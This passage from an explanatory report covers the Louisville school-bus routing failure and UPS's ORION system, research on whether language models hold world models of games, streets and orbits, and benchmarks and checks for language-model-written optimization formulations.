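The district had put question marks after three of these answers, so it may have been guessing as well. On a run with 15 stops and 45 pupils, stopping and boarding would take 22.5 minutes by the district's times and 11.25 by the shorter times. If the district was right, a bus would fall about 11 minutes further behind on each run and be more than half an hour late at its third school.

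The location data fit this pattern. On the first morning, 45 per cent of bus arrivals at schools that opened at 7:40 were late, compared with 82 per cent at schools that opened at 9:40. Prismatic Services warns that the data may include some false reports of lateness, though it thinks these can't account for all the late buses.

The district told AlphaRoute that buses could drop pupils off up to 40 minutes before school and collect them up to 40 minutes after it. Some staff believed they had made clear that this was only for exceptional cases. The formal model contained the limit but not that restriction, and the final schedule used the full allowance widely because doing so saves buses.

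The plan also omitted most of the stops for two schools and provided no stop for about 1,500 pupils who had kept their places at their old schools. Some routes did not allow for the equipment that disabled pupils are legally entitled to, and some directions told drivers to turn round in the middle of a street. AlphaRoute appears to have worked from a list of everyone entitled to a seat, without figures for how many pupils rode the bus, so the plan could reserve space for children who never travelled.

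AlphaRoute blamed the delays on about 5,000 stops that the district added after receiving the routes, without updating the travel times. Education Week (2023) reported that the superintendent, Marty Pollio, also said officials had added stops without allowing for the extra time. But many of those stops corrected omissions in the original plan, such as missing schools and pupils. Prismatic Services estimated how many stops the district needed for each omission it found. The estimates total about 5,000, though they are rough and may overlap, and neither side could say exactly why each stop was added. Both explanations can be true, since the original plan left pupils out and the corrected plan had the wrong times. AlphaRoute's chief executive has called several of the audit's findings untrue, according to Louisville Public Media (2024).

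Ordinary testing could have caught much of this. Comparing the plan's list of schools with the district's would have revealed the two missing schools, and driving a sample of routes would have tested the times. The district had little chance to do either because, according to the audit, the final routes arrived only about three weeks before term. It had also largely excluded its own transport department from the planning. Even so, several days before schools opened, district leaders had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

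The repairs were slow. In December 2023 the district's buses drove 45 per cent more miles than a year earlier, and many were still late in January. WDRB reported that in March 2024 the school board postponed a vote on a plan to end transport for 14,000 pupils. The plan would have reduced the target problem so that the available drivers could handle it.

### A simplified formal model that works

People investigated these four systems because something had gone wrong or they suspected it had. The cases show how a mismatch leads to harm, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the formal models that worked or those whose errors went unnoticed. The health-care algorithm's error could easily have gone unnoticed too, since researchers seldom get access to a commercial system's scores, inputs and results together.

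Leaving something out can also be deliberate and harmless. Prismatic Services describes a school district that assigns up to 150 pupils to a single bus. The bus could not hold them all, but past counts show that only a fraction of them ride it. Anne Arundel County in Maryland also used passenger counts to assign more pupils than seats when it changed its school start times. It needs 519 buses for about 64,000 eligible pupils, while Jefferson County needs more than 550 for about 63,000 in a smaller area. The comparison is loose because the audit gives no punctuality figures for Anne Arundel's buses.

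A larger example is ORION, the system that the parcel company UPS uses to plan the order of each day's stops for about 55,000 American drivers. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, put the cost of building and introducing it at more than $295 million, and the expected saving at $300 million to $400 million a year. These are the company's own figures. UPS also reported that early use of the system shortened the average driver's route by six to eight miles a day.

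ORION's formal model can't include every blocked road or awkward delivery, but a driver can see these things and change the order of the stops. A shorter route also usually saves UPS money, as long as the parcels still arrive on time. If the model is wrong about a street, it causes a late parcel or a longer drive that same day, and UPS can correct its data before the error spreads.

UPS tested the system on working routes and introduced it over several years. Jefferson County had also planned to start gradually, with new times and routes for a few schools in August 2022, but it dropped that stage and changed the whole district at once a year later.

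## Does fluency in language show that a system has a model of the world?

Investigators could trace the faults in Robodebt and the Louisville bus plan because people had written those formal models down, but there is no such written record of what a language model learns during training. A language model can produce fluent text about keys, streets and planets, but researchers disagree about whether it also contains a world model of these things.

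People who disagree about whether fluency shows a model of the world are often arguing about different abilities. Suppose a story begins, "Lila put the key in the box, then moved it to the drawer." A fluent system continues the story in natural sentences. A system that tracks states also records that the key is now in the drawer. A system with a causal model can use that record for tasks it wasn't trained on, such as working out where the key will land if someone turns the drawer upside down. Success at one is only weak evidence of success at the next.

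### Can a system learn about the world from text alone?

The best-known argument that fluency doesn't show this comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They hold that meaning connects the form of an expression, its letters or sounds, with something outside language, such as what the speaker wants to achieve. A system trained only on text receives only forms, so they argue that it can't learn the connection. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually answers in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

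In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of these debates, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that because a system is trained to predict the next word, predicting words is all it does. The training objective shapes what a system computes but does not fully describe it. Developers also train language models further on human preferences, and some philosophers argue that this selects for internal states that help produce factually accurate answers. Others reply that a person who has never seen a bear can still talk about bears, because they got the word from a community of speakers who have seen them, and that the same may be true of a language model.

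Bender and Koller's argument also leaves open whether the octopus can track states. The octopus might keep an accurate record of which islander has the coconuts without ever having seen a coconut.

Other sceptics focus more on how these systems work. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2022 that general intelligence requires replacing word-by-word prediction with systems that predict abstract representations of what will happen next. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models lack explicit models of the world that they can update, and has cited their illegal chess moves as a symptom.

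The philosopher Ben Levinstein takes a middle position. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* quotes his view that language models form "abstracted hypotheses about how some components of the world work", which operate alongside shallower rules of thumb. On this view, a system could have a good model of one subject and none of another, so researchers have to test each subject separately.

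### Reading a board from inside a network

According to Millière and Buckner, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. Researchers test the first condition with a probe, a simple program they train to read that information from the network's internal activity. To test the second, they alter the activity and check whether the output changes as the altered information would require.

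The classic experiment used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. Kenneth Li and others (2023) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on lists of moves without showing it a board or the rules. Using probes, they could tell from its internal activity which squares were empty and which player held the others. When they changed this activity as though one disc had been turned over, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. We would have no reason to expect this from a network that had only memorized move sequences.

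Millière and Buckner conclude that the network appears to have a world model in a minimal sense, because its internal states mirror the structure of the board and its success depends on them. In this report's terms, the experiment shows that the network tracks states. They also describe two stricter standards. One requires a single coherent representation of the game, but later analysis found a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict. The other requires the system to plan by trying out possible futures internally, and there is no evidence that the Othello network does this.

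### A network trained on taxi routes

Games and street maps have exact rules, so the simplest test of such a network is whether its next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a program can pass this test almost every time without any information about the board. Its example is a game in which players drop discs into a vertical grid with 7 columns and 1,000 rows until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

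Their main experiment used Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They trained three transformers on routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, north-west, east". The first learned from shortest routes, the second from shortest routes with travel times varied as if traffic had changed, and the third from random walks. Nearly all of the next turns the transformers produced were legal, and 97 per cent of the first transformer's routes were the shortest possible.

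Vafa and colleagues then used a harder test, checking whether the network accepted the same continuations after two partial routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. A network that recognises the intersection should do so, because any continuation possible after one route is possible after the other. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random.

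| Training routes | Same continuations accepted after both routes | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied traffic | 5% | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 99% | 74% |

The researchers reconstructed a street map from the routes the random-walk network produced for 6,400 trips. Their procedure kept to the real map wherever it could, but the result still contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network had not recovered the street map.

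Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same random-walk network's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current position from it with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections. They could also correctly predict from it which intersection a turn would lead to for 89 per cent of legal turns.

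The network also used this information. In one test, the researchers chose two intersections that were each one turn from the destination but required different turns to reach it. They replaced the network's internal record of the first intersection with its record of the second. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that was correct from the second intersection. When they used the record of a random intersection, the network chose that turn in 8 per cent of trials.

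Beckmann and colleagues think the network made roughly the same mistake as a driver who has a perfect map but is wrong about which corner the car has reached. Such a driver will attempt impossible turns, and anyone who reconstructs the map from those turns will draw streets that don't exist. The network represents its thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and when the signal for the current position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over. This happens most on long trips, when the destination is still far away. Test trips typically started 32 moves from their destination, while training routes started about 9 moves away.

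When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success on a demanding detour test from 63 to 72 per cent. The score for accepting the same continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These improvements support the explanation, but the last score is still well below 1, so the correction did not remove every fault. The continuation test also did not measure whether the network recognised a place. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the network had the right position after both routes, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test because of errors later on the way to the destination.

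The earlier conclusion is better supported for the networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read position with 90 per cent accuracy at only 13 per cent of intersections in one network and 17 per cent in the other, and both networks failed nearly all of the detours. Richens and colleagues proved that any sufficiently general agent has a world model, but their theorem doesn't guarantee one in networks like these because they are not competent at a wide enough range of goals.

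An accurate map inside the random-walk network is of little use to a passenger if the taxi still attempts an impossible turn. The cause of the error matters more to a developer, because a network that has not learned the streets needs different training data, while one that confuses its position may need practice on long trips. Changing the training objective can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained networks to predict their own next internal state along with the next turn, and the maps implied by their routes were closer to the real one.

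### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed a probe that, unlike these taxi tests, requires a network to learn a new task. A few examples never determine what a learner should predict for new cases, so every learner's predictions also depend on its own tendencies, called its inductive bias. Someone who knows Newton's laws, for example, will extend a few measurements of a falling ball in a way that fits those laws. The probe tests whether a trained network extends new data in a way that fits a particular world model.

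In one example, a walker starts at position 1 on a line with five positions, and a network learns to predict legal sequences of the moves "left", "right" and "stay". The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state.

1. The experimenter gives each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1.
2. The network trains on 100 sequences, each with the label of the position where it ends.
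3. The experimenter records which labels the network predicts for sequences outside those 100.
4. The experimenter returns to the original network and repeats the process with new random labels, 100 times in all.
5. The experimenter compares the predictions for pairs of sequences across all the repetitions.

Let φ(*x*) be the position where sequence *x* ends, and *m*(*x*) the label the network predicts for it. The comparison uses two probabilities:

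*R* = P( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*y*) | φ(*x*) = φ(*y*) )

*D* = P( *m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*y*) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*y*) ).

*R* is low if the network treats one position as several, and *D* is low if it treats several positions as one. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 0 means no information about the state and 1 is perfect. Since the labels are random, the probe measures only whether the predicted labels depend on the position, not whether they are right.

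When the line had five positions, every network tested made only legal moves, but the transformer scored 0.48 for *R* and 0.68 for *D*. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks did better when the line had fewer positions.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

The same researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' positions almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.9999). The state here consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so they used a version of the probe for continuous quantities, which compares the network's predictions with those of a learner given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

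They also trained the network to predict the force of gravity. Newton's law says that

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. They then used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the network's predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which distance has no effect. When a simple learner received the true states, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

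Missing information doesn't seem to explain the failure. Positions alone can't reveal everything in Newton's formula, because the force on a light planet depends on its mass but its orbit doesn't. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network the force at two moments in each test orbit, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other. The resulting law, *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ, was still wrong.

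But a network can do badly on the probe and still have learned something useful about the state. On Othello, a transformer trained to predict moves scored no better than an untrained one for *R* (0.70 against 0.71) and worse for *D* (0.62 against 0.84). Yet when both then learned to judge which colour had more discs on the board, the transformer already trained on moves was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the other. Across five types of network, those with better probe scores tended to learn such tasks better, so the probe measures something relevant, but it is a poor guide to how much this transformer gained from learning to predict moves.

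### Chess against an opponent that looks for errors

A network that almost always makes legal moves may still fail in positions that ordinary games seldom reach. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for such failures in chess. They trained 24 transformers on six collections of games, using four training methods. They call a network sound if its next move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so a single counterexample shows that it isn't.

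The networks trained on the largest collections of games made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary tests. Balogh and Jelasity then made each network play against an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. None of the 24 networks always replied legally. The network given standard training on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97 per cent of these contests.

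A network trained on 16 million games between people seemed much safer when contests began with openings from its training data, failing in just under 40 per cent of them. The failure rate rose to 67 per cent after 20 random legal moves and 86 per cent after 60. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that networks trained on human games had appeared reliable mainly because they steered play back towards familiar positions.

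Soundness is a strict standard, and people who understand chess sometimes make illegal moves too. It is harder to dismiss the high failure rates, or the fact that many of the networks trained on large collections became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The rules for moving a bishop don't depend on how long the game has lasted, so this suggests that the networks were not relying on the board alone.

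Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the board and found that the decoded board had little connection with the network's move. In one attack, the opponent tried to make the decoded board as inaccurate as possible, but this was a poor way to cause illegal moves. Of the illegal moves made by networks trained on the largest collections, at least four-fifths were also illegal on the decoded board, so the networks made these moves even though the information needed to reject them was present.

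### Why the small networks give different answers

This last finding seems to conflict with the Othello experiment, where changing the internal board changed the move. Part of the reason may be that Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last of the transformer's layers, which process the input in sequence. Beckmann and colleagues had the most success changing the taxi's position at layer 11 of 48. A chess network might also use its record of the board in earlier layers and leave an unused copy in the last, and a test of the last layer would miss the earlier use.

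Training data explains more of the difference. Networks trained only on good play learn little about what else the rules allow. In the taxi experiment, random walks produced a far better map than shortest routes did. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in two Othello networks. The one trained on artificial games kept playing almost perfectly after forced detours, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Championship players avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones, so records of their games offer little evidence of which moves are illegal and which are only bad.

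The answer also depends on which world model the tester has in mind. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by forces, and the ellipses alone predict the planets' positions very accurately. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that a transformer can learn either description. It learned a geometric model like Kepler's when it predicted from a long series of past positions, and a force-based model when it saw only a short series. Learning these models also required some general assumptions, such as that nearby points in space should have similar representations. A network that had learned ellipses would fail a test for Newton's laws, even though its model is adequate for predicting a planet's position.

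Vafa and colleagues found a similar alternative in Othello. When they trained a network to draw the board, it often put discs on the wrong squares but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. In the probe, the transformer was also more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same moves (*D* of 0.46, compared with 0.63 for boards that allowed different moves). The network seems to have kept roughly the information it needed to choose a legal move, much as a value-equivalent formal model keeps only what a particular set of decisions requires.

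Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network also gives similar representations to intersections that allow the same turns. They don't think this shows that the network lacks a map. The similarity makes many mistakes about position harmless, because when the network confuses two intersections, a turn that is legal at one is usually legal at the other.

### Tests of general language models

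Each of these networks learned a single subject from one kind of data. The orbit network's training data, for example, contained no text about gravity. General language models learn from enormous collections of text that include physics textbooks and the rules of chess, and the newer ones can write out long calculations before they answer. The small networks' failures show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent world model, but they don't establish a limit on what large language models can do.

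In an early test of general systems, Vafa and colleagues gave language models seating puzzles made up of statements about where three people were sitting, such as "Person B is two seats away from Person C". GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of statements allowed the same seating plans, it usually gave different answers about which statements could be added without contradiction, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is now mainly of historical interest.

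The orbit researchers later ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't retrain these commercial systems, and the full probe would have been expensive, so they put the data in the prompt. Each system received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, along with the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The researchers labeled the force values "outcomes" in the prompt and did not mention force.

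Under Newton's law, the outcome multiplied by the planet's squared distance from the sun stays the same throughout an orbit, which makes the outcome easy to calculate. In the researchers' sample prompt, the outcome is 0.0000291 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance there is about 728, so the product is about 0.0212. At (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657, so the outcome should be about 0.0000323.

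Most of the systems' predictions were poor, and none of the three sets followed Newton's law. All three systems had certainly encountered that law in training, so they probably didn't recognise where it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems and used a single style of prompt, and it provides little evidence about the systems that have since replaced these three.

Results on state tracking are much more favourable. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested people and language models on short stories about someone tidying a room. In a typical story, Anna puts a postcard in a box, moves a scarf from a basket to a drawer, finds a watch in the drawer and puts it in the box. The reader then has to say where one of the objects is. People found stories with three objects and three locations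 hardest.

The researchers recruited 48 people, who had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. After excluding anyone who scored below 50 per cent on a task, they analysed 41 people who answered in their own words and 43 who chose between two options. The first group averaged 75 per cent and the second 79 per cent.

| | Simplest stories | Hardest stories given to people |
|---|---|---|
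| People answering in their own words | 87% | 65% |
| People choosing between two options | 89% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | Near 100% | Near 100% |

Both language models also stayed near 100 per cent on a fifth level with four objects and four locations. Much smaller systems did well too. In the Pythia family, accuracy when choosing between two continuations rose from 54 per cent, barely better than guessing, with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) to 90 per cent with 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron report that 410 million parameters were enough to match people.

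A system might do well by knowing that people usually keep keys in drawers. The researchers therefore replaced the objects with made-up words such as "pothlard", and with unlikely things such as a volcano or happiness. Accuracy changed by no more than 3 percentage points, so this kind of association can't explain the results. In the easiest stories, which mention only one location, a system can also succeed by repeating that location. The harder stories rule this out because they mention several locations, and the last one mentioned is often wrong for the object in question.

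The comparison with people is less informative than it looks, because people had to remember the story under time pressure, while a language model can refer back to every word. People who could reread the story might also score near 100 per cent. The experiment shows that these systems keep track of objects in short stories, but it doesn't test what they would predict if someone turned the drawer upside down. It also measures only their answers, so it can't show how they arrive at them.

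Communications of the ACM describes evidence from inside a network for a related skill. Charles Jin, a doctoral student at MIT, trained a language model on short programs that control a simulated robot. The model eventually wrote correct programs for more than 90 per cent of requests, and a probe could read the robot's position and direction from the model's internal activity. The probe might have computed these itself from the commands, so Jin changed what the commands meant and tested whether the probe could adapt to the new meanings. It couldn't, which suggests that the model itself had been tracking the robot according to the original meanings.

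The language models that did well on the stories date from 2024, and none of the experiments described here tested the strongest systems of late 2026. Those systems may well do better on the seating puzzles and the orbits, but a high score could still come from either a causal model or training on text about very similar problems. Only testing a system on unfamiliar tasks or examining its internal activity can show which.

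### Combining language with an explicit model

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) argues that people tend to mistake fluency for intelligence, and that the same habit leads them to underestimate people who stutter. Tenenbaum distinguishes knowing the rules of a language from using it together with reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of how things work. Young children and mice can predict the effects of their actions without any language. Tenenbaum therefore thinks a system should start with a way of modelling the world and use language to extend it, rather than leave a language model to develop a world model by itself.

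Tenenbaum's group has built systems in which a language model translates a description into a probabilistic program, a formal model written as computer code in which some quantities are uncertain. Separate software then calculates what the program implies. In one experiment, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judged which colour would fall off more if someone bumped it. The language model turned each description into code for a physical simulation. Averaged over several translations and several runs, the simulations predicted people's answers almost as well as an earlier system had when both the system and the people were given pictures instead.

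A second prototype builds a new formal model for each question. For example, it might be given a story in which Val and Gale lost a canoe race to Sam and Kay, and have to estimate Sam's strength. The language model first lists in ordinary words what could matter, such as that athletes differ in strength and that stronger ones may try harder, then writes this as a program. If the story adds that Kay barely slept the night before, the language model describes how tiredness might affect a race and adds this to the program. With such additions, the prototype's answers were much closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning in words alone.

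Tenenbaum calls this work preliminary. The tests also measure agreement with human judgements, so a system would score higher for sharing people's mistakes about falling blocks. The main practical advantage is that someone can read the program and object to it, which is much harder with a network's internal activity. But the calculation depends on an accurate translation. If the language model leaves Kay's bad night out of the program, the software will calculate Sam's strength as though Kay had been fully rested.

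## When a language model writes the formal model, how often is it the right one?

In Tenenbaum's prototypes, a language model writes a formal model and separate software calculates what it implies. Businesses divide planning work in the same way. A planner describes a problem in ordinary words, and a language model turns the description into code that defines the variables, limits and objective. A solver then runs the code and returns a plan marked "optimal". *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such system handles supply-chain questions at Microsoft with 93 per cent accuracy. The planner no longer has to know how to write a formal model, but may also be unable to tell when the formal model is wrong.

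### Why error messages are not enough

Most of these systems include a repair loop: if the code crashes, the error message goes back to the language model, which tries again. This works for a misspelt variable or a missing bracket, but not for silent formulation errors, which produce no error message. Peran and colleagues report that only 21 to 31 per cent of failures are pure coding errors.

Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *TACIT*, give a small example. A manufacturer decides how many motors, *x*, to produce and how many machines, *y*, to assemble. Each machine needs one motor, but the formal model leaves this out:

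maximise 2*x* + 5*y*, subject to 2*x* + 3*y* ≤ 10 and *x* + *y* ≤ 4,

where *x* and *y* are whole numbers and neither is below zero. The two limits stand for production capacity and handling. The solver returns no motors and three machines, with a value of 15.

This plan is the best one within the two limits, so nothing prompts a repair. A person who knows the factory changes the plan to two motors and two machines, worth 14. The new plan is the best one when the formal model also requires *x* ≥ *y*.

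A language model may leave a limit like this out of the formal model because it overlooked a sentence in the description, or because the description never included the limit. Benchmarks mostly measure the first kind of failure.

### How often "optimal" is wrong

*Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) provides the broadest recent figures, covering 11 language models and 561 planning problems. For each problem, the language model received a description and a list of the data fields, and wrote code for the commercial solver Gurobi. The researchers ran the code on the data and counted an answer as right if the solver reported an optimum whose value matched a verified reference to about one part in a million.

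Of the 6,171 programs, 4,264 (69 per cent) gave the right value. Another 338 gave the wrong value but reported it as optimal, which is 7.3 per cent of the 4,602 programs that reported an optimal solution. The other 1,569 failed visibly because the language model produced no usable code, the code crashed, or the solver stopped without reaching an optimum. The table shows six of the 11 language models.

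| Language model | Right answers, out of 561 | Programs reporting an optimum | Wrong value among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 512 | 522 | 10 (1.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 447 | 470 | 23 (4.9%) |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 441 | 466 | 25 (5.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 442 | 478 | 36 (7.5%) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 208 | 245 | 37 (15.1%) |
| Qwen 3 32B | 313 | 369 | 56 (15.2%) |

The solver reported success more often for Claude Opus 4.6 than for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 gave more right answers. The study did not include the strongest systems of late 2026, which may well do better.

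The type of problem matters as much as the choice of system. The 11 language models were right 93.9 per cent of the time on problems that split into independent parts. Five other problems suited column generation, a technique that adds variables to the formal model as the solver needs them. On those, 41 of 55 programs reported an optimum, but only 15 were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best system overall, got none of the five right. With so few problems, an oddity in their wording could explain much of this. But these five and a group of problems that involve substituting or multiplying variables made up 9 per cent of the benchmark and produced 32 per cent of the wrong "optimal" values. The error rate on a planner's problem that resembles these is likely to be much higher than the average.

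### When many requirements interact

Results on harder problems are far worse. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces 190 problems about a retailer deciding what to order and when. A typical one has three to five products, four to eight periods, more than 20 parameters and 10 to 30 limits that affect one another. For example, a short shelf life reduces usable stock, so orders must arrive at the right time, which may conflict with delivery delays and limited storage.

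DeepSeek-V3.2 produced code that ran and returned a feasible plan for 91.1 per cent of these 190 problems, but it was right on only one (0.5 per cent). Allowing an error of 1 per cent in the value raised this to 3.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6's code ran successfully on fewer problems, 72.1 per cent, but was right on 22.6 per cent.

Some of the mistakes that Lian and colleagues describe lead the solver to find the best plan for a shop that could not exist. If a formulation doesn't set the older stock to zero at the start, the solver can fill the shelves on the first day with goods nobody paid for, and the total cost comes out near zero. If it counts shelf life in the wrong direction, fresh goods expire at once.

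The 7.3 per cent is a share of the programs that reported an optimum, while the 0.5 per cent is a share of all the problems. This difference does not explain most of the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on both benchmarks, and got 79 per cent of answers right on the September one and 23 per cent on the retail one.

The main reason is probably that many requirements have to be right at once. If a language model handles each requirement correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all of them right in 77 per cent of problems with five requirements but only 36 per cent of problems with 20. Real mistakes are not independent, but results from the same study give this explanation some support. On a set of shorter problems whose limits are easier to treat separately, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.4 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 60.1 per cent.

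The tests also differ in how they handle numbers. In the September study, software supplied the numbers when the code ran, whereas the retail descriptions contain every number and the language model has to copy each one into the formulation. The retail set also has only 38 basic designs, each used with five sets of numbers. A system that misunderstands one design is likely to fail all five versions, so the 190 results provide less independent evidence than 190 separate designs would.

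Lian and colleagues improved these results by making the language model work in stages, returning diagnostic messages to it and testing the formulation's behaviour. With these changes, every program from Claude Opus 4.6 ran but only 31.1 per cent were right, so a user who checked only whether the code ran would not notice that the rest were wrong. The share of its programs that ran but were wrong rose from about half to more than two-thirds, because many that used to crash now returned a wrong plan.

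### When the numbers are not ready to use

Both of these benchmarks supply the parameters the formal model needs. In practice, a planner often has spreadsheets that contain irrelevant columns, give revenue and expenses instead of profit, or stop at last month's demand. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) rewrites existing textbook-style problems to include these difficulties. The language model might have to pick out the relevant columns, calculate a parameter from others, or forecast one from at least seven past values.

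Scores generally fell when the numbers were in separate tables instead of in the description, even though the problem was the same. Across ten language models and several more elaborate methods, the best average score on any type of task was 0.77.

The measure gives partial credit, so the 77 per cent is not the share of answers that were right. If the reference value is *A* and the program returns *O*, the score is 1 − |*O* − *A*|/|*A*|, or zero if that is negative. The workshop's formal model that leaves out the limit on wood returns a profit of 800 when the right answer is 600, so it would score 0.67. Partial credit makes sense for the forecasting tasks, since two competent analysts may forecast different demand from the same history. But the score doesn't show whether an error comes from a slightly inaccurate forecast or a missing limit.

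### What counts as the right formulation?

A description can allow more than one reasonable formulation. Suppose the workshop has 98 units of wood this week. If every table and chair must be finished by Friday, the best plan is 18 tables and 2 chairs, for a profit of 580. If the joiners can finish a table next week and the owner counts part of its profit now, the best plan is 19.6 tables, for a profit of 588. The original description doesn't specify which case applies. The two profits differ by 1.4 per cent, so a benchmark that used one as its reference answer would mark the other wrong.

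The retail problems may contain cases like this. Their reference formulation measures storage before each period's sales and charges nothing for holding goods that expire at the end of the period. A real shop could follow other conventions, and if the problem description doesn't specify which to use, a language model that picks a different one has not made a mistake. This could explain some of the low scores, but not the results with shelves full of unsold goods.

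*Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models* proposes producing several candidate formulations, because no single one is sure to be reliable. If reasonable candidates recommend the same plan, the ambiguity does not affect the decision. If they disagree, the planner learns which question to settle. Agreement is weaker evidence when one language model wrote all the candidates, since it may have misread the same sentence each time.

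Reference answers can also be wrong. Peran and colleagues cite an estimate that 15 to 54 per cent of the annotations in common benchmarks contain errors. The reference answers in the September study and the retail set are probably more reliable, because at least two experts reviewed each September problem and the retail answers come from formulations written by hand.

Mistakes in the other direction are harder to notice, because a wrong formulation can return the right value. For example, if a benchmark gave the workshop 200 units of wood, it would mark the formal model that leaves out wood as correct. Peran and colleagues describe an evaluation in which a language model included half of the required limits and still reached the right objective value. The 7.3 per cent in the September study is the share of wrong values, so the share of wrong formulations may be higher.

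### Changing a number to see what happens

A planner with a new problem has no reference answer, so researchers have looked for checks that work without one. The ReLoop method changes a parameter drastically and solves the problem again. For instance, it cuts a capacity to a thousandth of its value or multiplies demand by 100. If the best value moves by less than 5 per cent, the method flags the parameter as probably missing from the formulation. In the workshop example, cutting the wood from 100 units to 0.1 should reduce the profit to zero. The formal model that omits wood still returns 800, so the method would flag wood as missing.

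This test detects omitted limits but often fails to detect incorrect ones. If the formulation allowed 1,000 units of wood instead of 100, the profit would still collapse when the test cut that figure, and the formulation would pass. The language model that wrote the formulation also lists the limits to test, so a limit it left out of the formulation may also be missing from the list. On the simpler problems, testing and repair raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 75.4 to 79.8 per cent. On the retail problems, they corrected none of its answers, because most of the remaining errors were in the structure of the formulation.

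The 5 per cent threshold can also produce false alarms, since a correct formulation's result may barely change when a minor cost changes. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, replaced it with tests that any faithful formulation must pass. For example, more capacity can never make the best plan worse. If raising a budget from 200 to 401 makes the result worse, the formulation is wrong, even if the right answer is unknown.

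They tried these tests on 326 correct formulations and on versions with deliberate errors. The tests flagged none of the correct formulations, whereas their own version of the threshold test flagged 54.9 per cent. The tests detected 56.1 per cent of the main kinds of error, and 40.4 per cent of errors that left the optimal value unchanged, which a comparison with the reference value cannot detect.

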